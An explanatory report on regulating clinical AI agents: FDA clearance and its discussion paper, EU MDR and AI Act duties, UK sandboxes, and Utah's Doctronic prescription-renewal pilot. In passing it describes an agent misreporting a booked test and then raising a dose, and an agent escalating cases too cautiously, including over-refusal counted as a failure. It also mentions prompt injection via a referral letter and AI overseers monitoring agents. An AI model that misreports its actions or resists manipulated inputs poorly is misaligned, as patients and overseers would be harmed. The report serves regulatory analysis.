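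UpDoc shows that a company can put a conversational agent in front of fixed clinical rules and obtain 510(k) clearance, apparently without a new clinical trial. It also shows that the FDA will let software change a patient's dose without a clinician approving each change, if the clinician has set the rule and its limits. The agency had already allowed this with d-Nav, which has no conversational agent.

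The case gives very little indication of how the FDA would treat an agent that chooses the treatment itself. UpDoc markets a platform that adjusts medicines, triggers follow-up tests, coordinates with care teams and writes in the health record, but the December clearance covers only instructions about insulin for one disease. Some of the other functions may not count as devices, but a hospital that sees "FDA-cleared" on the platform should ask which functions the FDA reviewed. The heart-failure agents in ADVOCATE, including UpDoc's, will need their own applications.

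### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The agency's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change. It also leaves open whether existing law allows the FDA to do what the paper discusses. A company can't rely on the paper to get clearance, and the FDA can't cite it as a requirement.

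The paper is nevertheless the clearest guide to the agency's thinking. A conventional device takes a limited set of inputs, such as a scan or a row of test results. A language model can receive almost any sentence and may answer the same one differently each time, so nobody can test every case. The FDA suggests an approach it calls competency-based assessment, which draws on how doctors are trained. Medical schools examine a sample of a student's knowledge, and hospitals then watch her work under supervision and keep assessing her afterwards.

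#### Activity and consequence

The FDA would first place each function on a grid. One axis measures how independently the software acts, in four stages: giving information that doesn't direct anyone, directing a person to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other measures the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports the following examples, among others, from the FDA's paper.

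| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software directs a person | Suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Advises whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust long-acting insulin |
| Software acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts the orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

More evidence would be needed toward the bottom right. The FDA would judge an output by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it mere information. Reviewers would also look at how a conversation develops, because one that begins with general facts can drift into telling the patient what to take. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) adds that the agency is considering two opposite errors in tools that advise patients when to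 seek care. Sending too few people to hospital delays treatment, while sending too many causes anxiety and unnecessary care and may teach patients to ignore the advice.

UpDoc is hard to place on this grid. The FDA lists advice on adjusting long-acting insulin among the more serious examples, and UpDoc's main function is to give such advice. If the agency assessed the whole function, it might expect more evidence than the 2025 summary describes. If it assessed only the generative part, which collects the data, the function might appear less risky, though a misheard glucose reading can still lead to a wrong dose.

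The line between supervised and independent action also depends on what the supervisor does. A doctor who has seven seconds to review each proposal is not really supervising the agent, yet a maker could move its agent to a lower-risk position on the grid by adding such a doctor. The grid would work better if the maker had to show that its supervisors catch errors.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies further gaps in the FDA's paper. The FDA doesn't explain how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III, or what evidence each part of the grid would require. It also doesn't settle which generative functions are devices, the most urgent question for many developers.

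#### Ten things to test

The next step would be benchmarking, which means running many tests without patients. The FDA suggests ten elements and would choose among them based on the device's use and risk. The table is based on Innolitics' account.

| Group | Element | What testers might look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | How soon it passes an evolving case to a person; false reassurance |
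| Safety | Staying within its task | Resistance to prompt injection and emotional pressure; refusing too much also counts as a failure |
| Safety | Knowing its limits | False confidence where evidence is disputed or out of date |
| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| Clinical skill | Gathering information | Follow-up questions; settling on a diagnosis too early |
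| Clinical skill | Numbers | Doses by weight or kidney function, units, implausible values |
| Clinical skill | Communication | Clear language, empathy, pressure on the patient, automation bias |
| Reliability | Consistency | Repeated runs, rephrased questions, long conversations |
| Reliability | Performance across groups | Dialects, accents, reading levels, demographics |
| Agents | Agentic competencies | Planning within safe limits, noticing tool errors, stopping for a person before irreversible actions |

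Only the last element is specific to agents, but it covers several failures researchers have found. A test of whether an agent notices tool errors could resemble Zhan and colleagues' experiments with faulty tools. A test of irreversible actions would have to examine the agent's steps as well as its final answer.

The FDA would test the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone". This is sensible, because Lee and colleagues found that an agent's design can greatly change a model's behaviour. The agency also recognises that public benchmarks can leak into training data, become too easy and fail to represent the people who will use the device.

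Other AI systems could do some of the grading. The FDA would want all judges, including language models, to be independent of both the company selling the device and the developer of the underlying model. As with supervisory agents, an AI judge from another company may still make the same errors as the device, so human experts would need to check a sample of the grades.

#### Five ways to confirm the results

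Benchmarks can't show how an agent works among real patients and staff. The FDA therefore describes five forms of clinical confirmation, in rising order of rigour and exposure of patients:

1. Retrospective evaluation runs the device on data from past patients.
2. Shadow deployment runs it silently on current cases.
3. Standardised patient interactions use trained actors.
4. Clinician adjudication has doctors judge the device's work on real cases.
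5. A prospective study follows patients whose care involves the device, and may assign them to it at random.

Innolitics quotes the FDA as saying that clinical confirmation "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case". For software that only provides information, one of the first four may well be enough. An agent that changes heart-failure drugs on its own would need a prospective study before wide use, even if its benchmark scores were excellent, because those four can't show what happens to patients over weeks of its decisions.

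The FDA also has to decide what counts as good enough when a question has no single right answer. It suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with "a median clinician in practice". These standards could be quite different. A panel with time to discuss each case may set a standard that few working doctors meet, while about half of all doctors do better than the median one. Neither comparison accounts for patients who would otherwise receive no follow-up.

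The agency also asks how companies should choose the number of cases in these studies, and acknowledges that some designs may be too small to measure effectiveness in the traditional way. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, raises a problem that comes before that choice. Device makers normally derive their pass marks from a specification of what the product should do, and the paper doesn't discuss how to write one for software whose answers vary.

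#### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

The FDA's most consequential suggestion is that it might "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device if its maker monitors it more closely after sale. The maker could repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift, a change in performance over time. The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this monitoring, which is the role of Stanford's overseer in ADVOCATE.

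Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before sale captures one version of the software in one group of patients, months before launch, and can cost more than a young company has. Monitoring continues for as long as people use the product. Innolitics has a commercial interest in easier clearance, but it has a point about rare errors. If an agent gives 10,000 instructions a week and five are unsafe, a study of 300 instructions before sale would have only a 14% chance of including an unsafe one.

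Monitoring exposes patients to unsafe instructions until reviewers find one. If the agent gives 10,000 instructions a week, about five of them unsafe, clinicians who review 100 a week will need about 20 weeks on average to find the first unsafe one. By then the agent will have given about 100. Reviewing 1,000 a week would shorten the wait to two or three weeks, but at five minutes each it would take 83 hours of clinicians' time every week. Relying on monitoring therefore seems reasonable for errors that a patient can recover from. For an overdose that could kill, a maker should have to rule out the error by design, for example with a fixed maximum dose.

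The FDA would also need the power and the will to act on what monitoring finds. Lenz thinks that the suggestions for testing before sale fit existing processes but that those for monitoring may require new legal authority. She says the agency has previously stated that later data could fill gaps in the evidence but, in her experience, has been reluctant to accept that arrangement in practice.

The FDA's TEMPO pilot already lets companies collect data from real patients without first obtaining the usual authorisation. MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

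#### When the foundation model changes

A company that builds its agent on a rented foundation model may not control when that model changes. For example, a heart-failure agent might pass its tests in March, and the model's developer might release an update in June. The agent could then ask fewer questions about breathlessness, even though its own code hasn't changed. The FDA asks how makers should detect and respond to such updates. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. A contract could require notice before any change, and the maker could keep using a fixed version until the new one has passed the original benchmarks.

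Innolitics had earlier proposed rerunning a test every night to catch unannounced changes. The test would detect a large shift in the cases it covers, but a test of 200 ordinary cases could easily miss a new error in a rare one.

Device makers may also know little about how the model works. The FDA therefore suggests a voluntary "master file", in which the model's developer would give the agency confidential information about the model's design, training data, known failures in healthcare and plans for updates. If the developer agreed, device makers could refer to the file in their applications without seeing its contents. In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to the files that makers of gel capsules use to keep their ingredients secret from the drug companies they supply.

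A master file would not approve the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product works. The files would also be hard to get. The FDA concedes that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose", since healthcare is a small part of their business and the information is valuable to rivals. Device makers could create an incentive by favoring models with a file, but only if they had several good models to choose from.

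#### The questions on agents

The FDA has said little so far specifically about agents beyond the tenth benchmark element. According to Covington, the agency says some agents may be devices and others may not, depending on their functions. It proposes no separate framework for agents and asks whether systems that plan several steps and use outside tools need additional evaluation and oversight.

The FDA assesses individual functions, but an agent's risks often arise from how its functions interact. For example, an agent might both book appointments, which is normally not a device function, and advise on doses, which is. If it wrongly records that it has booked a blood test, it could then raise a dose on the assumption that someone will check the patient's potassium next week. Because the booking error can lead to a dosing error, a reviewer would need to test the whole sequence, even though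 the law covers only part of it.

### What the comments asked for

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, a report by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and foundation model companies, wants the FDA to limit its use of the grid. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the grid to decide how much evidence a product needs, but opposes using it to determine a product's legal class or route to market. The Chamber also wants the FDA to apply the exclusions in section 520(o) first. It warns that sharp boundaries would tempt companies to design products around the categories instead of the risks. The warning is fair, but the Chamber also asks for clear, objective criteria for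 placing each product, and such criteria tend to create sharp boundaries.

The Chamber also rejects the word "competency" because it could imply that a system has general, human-like ability. It would prefer tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs a clinician. The KlinikeBench results partly support this view, since the best agents usually named the right disease but often skipped required steps. But patients will raise problems that the maker didn't list, and a narrow set of tests won't cover them.

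Organisations of doctors and hospitals are more concerned with who is responsible. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that they want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of these devices because they think the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. That argument is convincing for faults in the software, which a family doctor has no means of testing, but less so when a hospital connects an agent to records the hospital knows are unreliable.

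The American Medical Association (AMA) called in its comment for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. In a statement to a Senate committee, summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA outlines 4 AI policy priorities*, it asked lawmakers to prioritise physician oversight and to make doctors full partners from a tool's design to its use. It also warned against fragmented or duplicate rules. On the FDA's grid, these priorities would favour supervised over independent action, though the AMA, as an association of doctors, also has a professional interest in keeping doctors in a supervising role.

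Some of these disagreements predate the paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that after an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, the device makers' association AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology thought the routes to market needed updating. The competency approach has since led some legal experts to question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, a field that state licensing boards normally control, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

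The FDA has said it will use the responses to develop guidance but has not given a date. The policy was still at the planning stage when Reuter (2026) reviewed the comments on 3 November in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*. Earlier AI rules suggest a long wait. Covington recalls that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, with important guidance following years later. Meanwhile, the agency made policy through individual decisions, and approved its first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had expressly authorised them. Companies building clinical agents are likely to study UpDoc's clearance because it shows them a design that the FDA has already accepted.

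## What do European, UK and international rules require of clinical agents?

A company selling a clinical agent in the European Union must comply with two laws. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since 2021, treats the agent as a medical device. The AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for problems specific to AI, but the EU has postponed the most important ones for medical agents until August 2028. The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, where the device regulator is using supervised trials to develop its approach. The World Health Organization (WHO) has published non-binding advice.

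### How the MDR classifies an agent

As in the US, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The imagined follow-up agent for heart failure would therefore be a medical device if it changed patients' drug doses, even within limits set by a cardiologist.

Rule 11 of the MDR's Annex VIII sets the risk class of most medical software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is Class IIa by default, and goes in a higher class if those decisions could do more harm. The examples below come from guidance by the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities.

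| Class | Rule 11 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | All other medical software | An app that estimates fertile days for a couple trying to conceive |
| IIa | Informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment | A program that ranks treatment options for a doctor |
| IIb | The decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, or surgery | An app that detects abnormal heartbeats and informs a doctor |
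| III | The decision could cause death or irreversible harm | Image analysis that guides treatment of an acute stroke |

Rule 11 is worded for software that informs someone else's decision. An agent that makes the decision itself doesn't fit that wording well, though it would be strange to put it in a lower class than software that only advises. Some heart-failure drugs can raise potassium to a fatal level, which points to Class III. The maker might argue for Class IIb because the patients are stable and the software caps every dose. The committee's guidance gives this argument some support, since it bases the class on the seriousness of the patient's condition as well as on what the software does.

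The outcome of that argument matters to the maker because the MDR normally requires a clinical investigation, a study in patients, for a Class III device unless an exception applies. A Class IIb device also needs clinical evidence, but its maker can rely more on existing data. The FDA cleared UpDoc's insulin software without a new clinical study, but a European company with a Class III agent could not assume it would be allowed to do the same.

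Makers of Class I software usually declare themselves that it meets the rules. For the higher classes, a notified body has to check the maker's quality system and technical documents. Notified bodies are independent testing organisations, often private companies, that national authorities appoint. If the agent passes, it receives a CE mark and the maker can sell it throughout the EU.

### What the AI Act adds

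The AI Act classes a medical AI system as high-risk if it is a device, or a safety component of one, that a notified body must check under device law. Rule 11 therefore largely determines an agent's status under both laws. A heart-failure agent in Class IIb or III would be high-risk, while an app in Class I would not.

| Duty | What the AI Act requires | What this could mean for the heart-failure agent |
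|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | The maker identifies, tests and reduces foreseeable risks throughout the product's life | Testing what the agent does when a blood result is missing, old or from another patient |
| Logging (Article 12) | The system automatically records events that help people trace problems | A record of which potassium result the agent read, what it ordered and whether the order went through |
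| Human oversight (Article 14) | People can understand the system's limits, override it and stop it | A cardiologist can reverse a dose change, or pause the agent for one patient or for all of them |
| Robustness and security (Article 15) | The system performs consistently and withstands errors and attacks | Resistance to instructions hidden in a referral letter |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | The maker collects and analyses data on performance | Comparing hospital admissions and dangerous potassium levels before and after each update |

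Article 14 requires human oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and setting. It does not require a human in the loop, so a maker could propose that a nurse watches the agent and steps in when necessary. Under the article, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is weak protection, since doctors in the trials described earlier followed wrong advice even after training in how to question AI.

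Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act sets no limit on how many patients one person may oversee. Six months may also be too short if an injury comes to light a year later.

Logs are harder to interpret when several agents share the work. Xie and colleagues report proposals to record the agents' messages to one another in ordinary language, so that investigators can follow how the agents reached a decision. A list of completed orders would count as a log under a narrower definition, but it would not show which agent misread a blood test.

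A hospital that adapts a general chatbot to change doses could take on the maker's duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then requires the original supplier to provide technical documents, known failure modes and access for testing. The supplier can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The Omnibus also requires a written agreement on information and technical access between a company that builds an agent on a rented model and the model's supplier. It makes breaches of either provision punishable by fines.

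#### One assessment for both laws

Under the Omnibus, the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the device assessment, so a maker does not need two separate approvals. Because the body has to be competent in the technology, the Omnibus includes a list of codes showing which kinds of AI each body may assess. One code covers generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models, and another covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI".

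Our heart-failure agent seems to fit both descriptions, but we can't tell from the list whether its notified body would need both codes. Requiring both would make sense, because someone who can judge a language model's answers may not know how to test a long series of tool calls.

Bodies that assess medical devices and meet certain conditions can start assessing AI before they have the new designation, but they must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028.

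### What applies in December 2026

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates resulting from the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The last column shows how they apply to the imagined agent.

| Date | What applies | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Already in force | The MDR, and the AI Act's rules on banned practices, staff training, transparency and general-purpose models | It needs a CE mark, and patients must know they are talking to an AI |
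| 2 December 2026 | The marking rule for synthetic content now also covers systems sold before August 2026 | An older voice agent must mark its speech as artificial in a form that software can detect |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III | Relevant if the agent also sorts emergency patients by urgency |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products, including medical devices | The duties in the previous table apply |

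The delay happened mainly because technical standards were late. These standards specify what a phrase such as "appropriate human oversight" requires, in enough detail for a company to build a compliant system and an inspector to check it. According to the European Commission, Europe's standards organisations missed their August 2025 deadline.

Patients still have some protection during the delay, because the MDR already requires risk management and monitoring after sale. But the MDR has no equivalent of Article 14's detailed rules on human oversight, which matter more for an agent than for most devices. The Omnibus also softened the rule on staff training. Makers and hospitals must now take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee a particular level of understanding.

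Agents that reach the market before August 2028 may remain exempt from the high-risk duties after that date. The Omnibus exempts them until their design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, and this deadline may apply to agents built for some public hospitals.

This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid improvements that would end the exemption. Replacing the foundation model seems to be a significant change, since it could alter every conversation the agent has. A smaller update by the model's developer would be harder to classify.

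The Commission must also decide by 2 August 2027 where the AI Act duplicates device law. It can limit specific duties, including those on risk management, logging and oversight, if device law protects patients at least as well and the overall level of protection does not fall. It cannot limit the hospital's duties under Article 26. The MDR's rules could plausibly replace some of the paperwork on risk management, but it is harder to see what could replace the human oversight requirements in Article 14.

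### Revising the device rules

A second reform could take medical devices out of most of the AI Act before the high-risk duties apply to them. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* describes a Commission proposal of 16 December 2025 to simplify the device rules and move devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, and lawmakers are supposed to write matching requirements into the law for each product.

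The Omnibus has already done this for machinery, ordering the Commission to add AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. For medical agents, the effect of the move would depend on whether the final law contains an equally firm instruction and deadline. Otherwise, a maker's clear duty to design for human oversight could disappear with nothing comparable to replace it.

The proposal would also change the device rules. Marcelo Trevino, a regulatory specialist, lists the main changes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* (2026): lower risk classes for some devices, no fixed five-year renewal of certificates, special routes for breakthrough products and more predictable timelines. The lower classes matter most for software because, under the present AI Act, a program that dropped from Class IIa to Class I would normally lose its independent check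 and its high-risk status.

Device makers have pushed for separate treatment. MedTech Europe's *MedTech Monthly May 2026* (2026) reports that the industry group lost this argument in the Omnibus negotiations, which kept medical technology under the high-risk rules. It also reports that the group would keep pressing its case in the device reform. Its members' complaint about duplication is reasonable, though the Omnibus now provides for a single assessment and a way to remove overlapping duties.

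In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, calls the plan a "sector exit" from the AI Act. It warns that fewer independent checks and weaker AI requirements would endanger patients. Testing organisations have a financial interest in those checks, but the alternative the association proposes in *Medizinprodukte* would also reduce some of their work. Manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety would face less testing and lower costs. This might help an established pacemaker manufacturer more than a new company with its first agent.

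None of this is law yet. The European Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. National health ministers agreed on their own position on 8 December 2026, as Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU-Staaten einigen sich auf gemeinsame Position* reports. The full Parliament planned to vote in early 2027, according to the Council of the EU (2026). Parliament and the Council must then agree on a text.

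According to a progress report by the Council of the EU (2026), the proposal had no impact assessment because the key features of existing law would stay the same. That may be true of the system of notified bodies, which the proposal keeps, but it is much less convincing for AI software, which would move from one legal regime to another.

### Does a fixed intended use suit an agent?

Both EU laws start from what the maker says the product is for. Oscar Freyer, Sanddhya Jayabalan, Jakob Kather and Stephen Gilbert criticise this approach most directly in *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare* (2025), a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, where they argue that regulation has to move beyond treating devices as static products. *Researchers present regulatory solutions for safe implementation of AI in medicine*, from their research centre in Dresden, the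 EKFZ for Digital Health, describes a growing mismatch between autonomous agents and the device rules in both Europe and the US.

A patient might tell the heart-failure agent that her knee hurts and ask whether she can take ibuprofen, which can worsen heart failure. The agent's stated purpose is to adjust her heart drugs, so the maker may have no evidence about its advice on knee pain. If the agent says nothing, she may take the ibuprofen, but if it also advises her on the knee, its actual use becomes wider than the one the notified body assessed. A more capable agent could handle hundreds of such questions, and the maker can't run a separate study for each.

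Freyer and colleagues propose that regulators use enforcement discretion in the short term, which means accepting that a product is a device but not enforcing some of the requirements. Regulators could then offer voluntary alternative pathways, letting an agent onto the market with less evidence and judging it on its performance in real care. Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Agents* reports that, in the long term, regulators might treat agents more like medical professionals, with structured training and more autonomy as they demonstrate competence.

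According to the same account, the researchers consider regulatory sandboxes useful for testing but too demanding to scale up. Every EU country must have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2027. The Omnibus also lets makers of high-risk medical AI test it in real conditions outside a sandbox, although other laws on such testing still apply. These changes will help companies collect evidence, but an agent's purpose can still be too broad to test.

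Gilbert, quoted by TU Dresden (2025), calls for "bold and forward-thinking reforms". The case for caution is strong, especially about enforcement discretion, which removes requirements at once while the monitoring meant to replace them takes time to build. A fixed purpose also forces a company to state what its agent can do safely. If the purpose were "helping patients with their health", a notified body would have no clear basis for failing the agent.

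The rules could restrict an agent's actions more tightly than its conversation. The heart-failure agent could listen to any complaint, give a few approved warnings about drugs such as ibuprofen, and pass everything else to a nurse. Its prescribing tool would still accept only the drugs and doses that the notified body had assessed. Existing law can accommodate such a product without reform. Freyer and colleagues' criticism applies more strongly to an agent meant to manage all of a patient's conditions, because no fixed list of actions would cover that task.

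### The UK's trials and commission

Great Britain kept device rules based on older EU directives, which put much stand-alone software in Class I. A company can therefore use its own declaration to sell some products that would need an independent check under Rule 11. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's device regulator, has been planning for several years to move riskier software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU's MDR.

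In 2024 the MHRA opened the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox where companies, regulators and the health service examine how to test products that the existing rules handle badly. Taking part does not mean a product is approved. The pilot included a Philips system that drafts the summary of a radiology report and AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, which uses a language model to answer clinicians' questions from medical guidelines. Another project, by Newton's Tree, monitors AI tools in hospitals for drift. A second round of seven products, announced in October 2025, included software that writes clinical notes.

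These products raise some of the same questions as agents, such as how to detect invented statements and who should notice when performance declines. But the pilot's language-model products wrote text for a clinician to use and didn't change anyone's treatment, so the pilot provides little information about what evidence an agent would need before it could act.

The MHRA also set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025, chaired by Alastair Denniston, an eye doctor and professor of regulatory science. It asked the public how to keep patients safe as AI systems change and how to divide responsibility among makers, healthcare organisations and clinicians. The commission was to recommend a new framework during 2026. Its recommendations are advisory and would take effect only if the government and the MHRA turned them into rules.

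### The WHO's guidance

The WHO's January 2024 guidance, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health: guidance on large multi-modal models*, makes more than 40 recommendations about large models that can take in text, images and other data. It recommends that governments assign a regulator to assess and approve such models for use in health, and that they require independent audits after release. It also warns about automation bias. The guidance concentrates on models that produce answers, so it gives little help with deciding which actions an agent may take alone. It may be most useful to countries without an established system for regulating medical software.

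### How the approaches compare

| | What triggers oversight | Who checks | How it handles changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU device law | A medical purpose; possible harm sets the class | The maker for Class I, a notified body above that | The notified body reviews significant changes |
| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | A device that needs a notified body | The same body, in the same assessment | A substantial change needs a new assessment, unless the maker planned for it in the first one |
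| Great Britain | A medical purpose, under older classes | The maker for Class I, an approved body or recognised EU body above that | Independent review of significant changes above Class I; the MHRA supports advance change plans in principle |
| WHO guidance | Use of a large model in health | A government regulator and independent auditors | Repeated audits after release |

The AI Act's treatment of planned changes resembles the FDA's change control plans, but the EU goes further on foundation models. It already requires their developers to tell companies that build on them what the models can do and where they fail, whereas the FDA has only suggested a voluntary file.

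European product classification gives less weight to autonomy than the FDA's proposed grid, which would separate an agent that suggests a new dose from one that orders it. Rule 11 bases the class on how much harm the decision could do, so both agents would probably be in the same class. Article 14 would require oversight to match the agent's autonomy, but not until August 2028. Until then, how closely a person must watch the agent that orders the dose depends largely on what its maker proposes, what the notified body accepts and what the hospital adds.

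## Should an agent be licensed like a clinician, and who answers for its mistakes?

The FDA can let a company sell an agent, but US states decide who may practise medicine, as the law firm Dinsmore notes in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, and they license people. Utah has agreed not to enforce some of its rules against one company so that an AI agent can renew prescriptions. Some doctors would prefer a formal licensing system for agents, modelled on their own. Under either arrangement, a patient injured by an agent could have trouble establishing who is responsible.

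### What device law leaves open

The FDA might clear the imagined heart-failure agent after finding that it chooses doses accurately. A pharmacist could still refuse a prescription the agent issued in its own name, because state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

An agent can therefore prescribe only if a state changes its law, waives it, or has a licensed person put their name on the agent's prescriptions. Utah used both a waiver and a licensed person's name.

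The renewal agent may also be a medical device, since it judges whether a patient should stay on a drug. But the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That leaves most of the checking to Utah.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run a regulatory sandbox. The office can suspend a rule for one company for up to 12 months at a time, but only if the agency that enforces the rule also signs. The office's first medical partner was Doctronic, which offers a chatbot that gives health information and $39 video visits with doctors.

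The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. The state's Division of Professional Licensing promised not to act against Doctronic for letting unlicensed software authorise prescription renewals. It made a similar promise to the doctors named on the prescriptions. Privacy law still applies, and patients can still sue.

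In legal commentary on Utah's pilot, JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* calls the waiver "minimal on its face", while Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* calls the pilot a significant departure from the usual state controls. Both descriptions are fair, because the state had to waive only a few rules to let software do a doctor's job.

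Under the agreement, a renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves her identity through an outside service and photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The software reads the label, checks that the name matches, and looks up her prescriptions in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.
3. The agent asks whether the drug is working and whether she has had side effects. It also asks about her other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests.
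4. It applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.
5. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

The agent can't start a new drug or change a dose, and the patient can ask for a human at any point. After a limited number of renewals, she must see a clinician.

#### Which drugs it covers

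Doctronic's list has about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics, and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to a memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026).

The last exclusion is less strict than it sounds. The list attached to the agreement includes spironolactone, a heart-failure drug that can raise potassium, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors normally adjust using blood tests. The memo proposed requiring laboratory results for patients on several listed drugs, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. It also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The office has since removed flecainide and the headache drug butalbital from the list.

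#### Three phases of review

The agreement reduces the doctors' role in stages. These were the original terms:

| Phase | When a doctor reviews the agent's decision | Which decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One | Before the prescription reaches the pharmacy | All of them, for the first 250 patients |
| Two | Afterwards | All of them, for the next 1,000 patients |
| Three | Afterwards | A sample of 5–10% each month |

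Published accounts disagree about whether the threshold of 250 refers to patients or prescriptions. The threshold in the signed agreement was 250 patients, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later changed the rule. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a group of medicines can now leave phase one, with the office's approval, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions within that group.

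The new rule is much safer. Under the old one, the agent could have started renewing antidepressants and blood thinners without a doctor's prior approval after 250 patients had renewed blood-pressure pills. The agreement lists drugs in at least nine classes. If the office's groups follow those classes, moving them all into phase two would take at least 2,250 prescriptions.

Utah's agreement with Doctronic requires the company to measure how often doctors agree with its agent, but doesn't set a minimum rate. Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, requires doctors to agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

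### The first five months

Utah published results from the first five months in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and judged 69% of the escalations appropriate. For every 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

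| The agent's decision | The doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information, such as a laboratory result | 6 |
| Pass to a doctor | Agreed | 19 |
| Pass to a doctor | Thought the agent was too cautious | 9 |

Most of the agent's possible mistakes were on the cautious side. The six renewals that doctors questioned matter more than the nine needless escalations, because an unsafe renewal could put a patient in hospital, while an unnecessary escalation takes some of a doctor's time.

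A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first doctor had questioned, and usually sided with the agent. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the agent recommended one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. But this procedure could only raise the agreement rate, whereas second opinions on the renewals that the first doctor had approved might have lowered it. State of Utah officials concluded in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, that doctors agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with one another. To test that conclusion properly, second doctors would need to review a random sample of all the cases.

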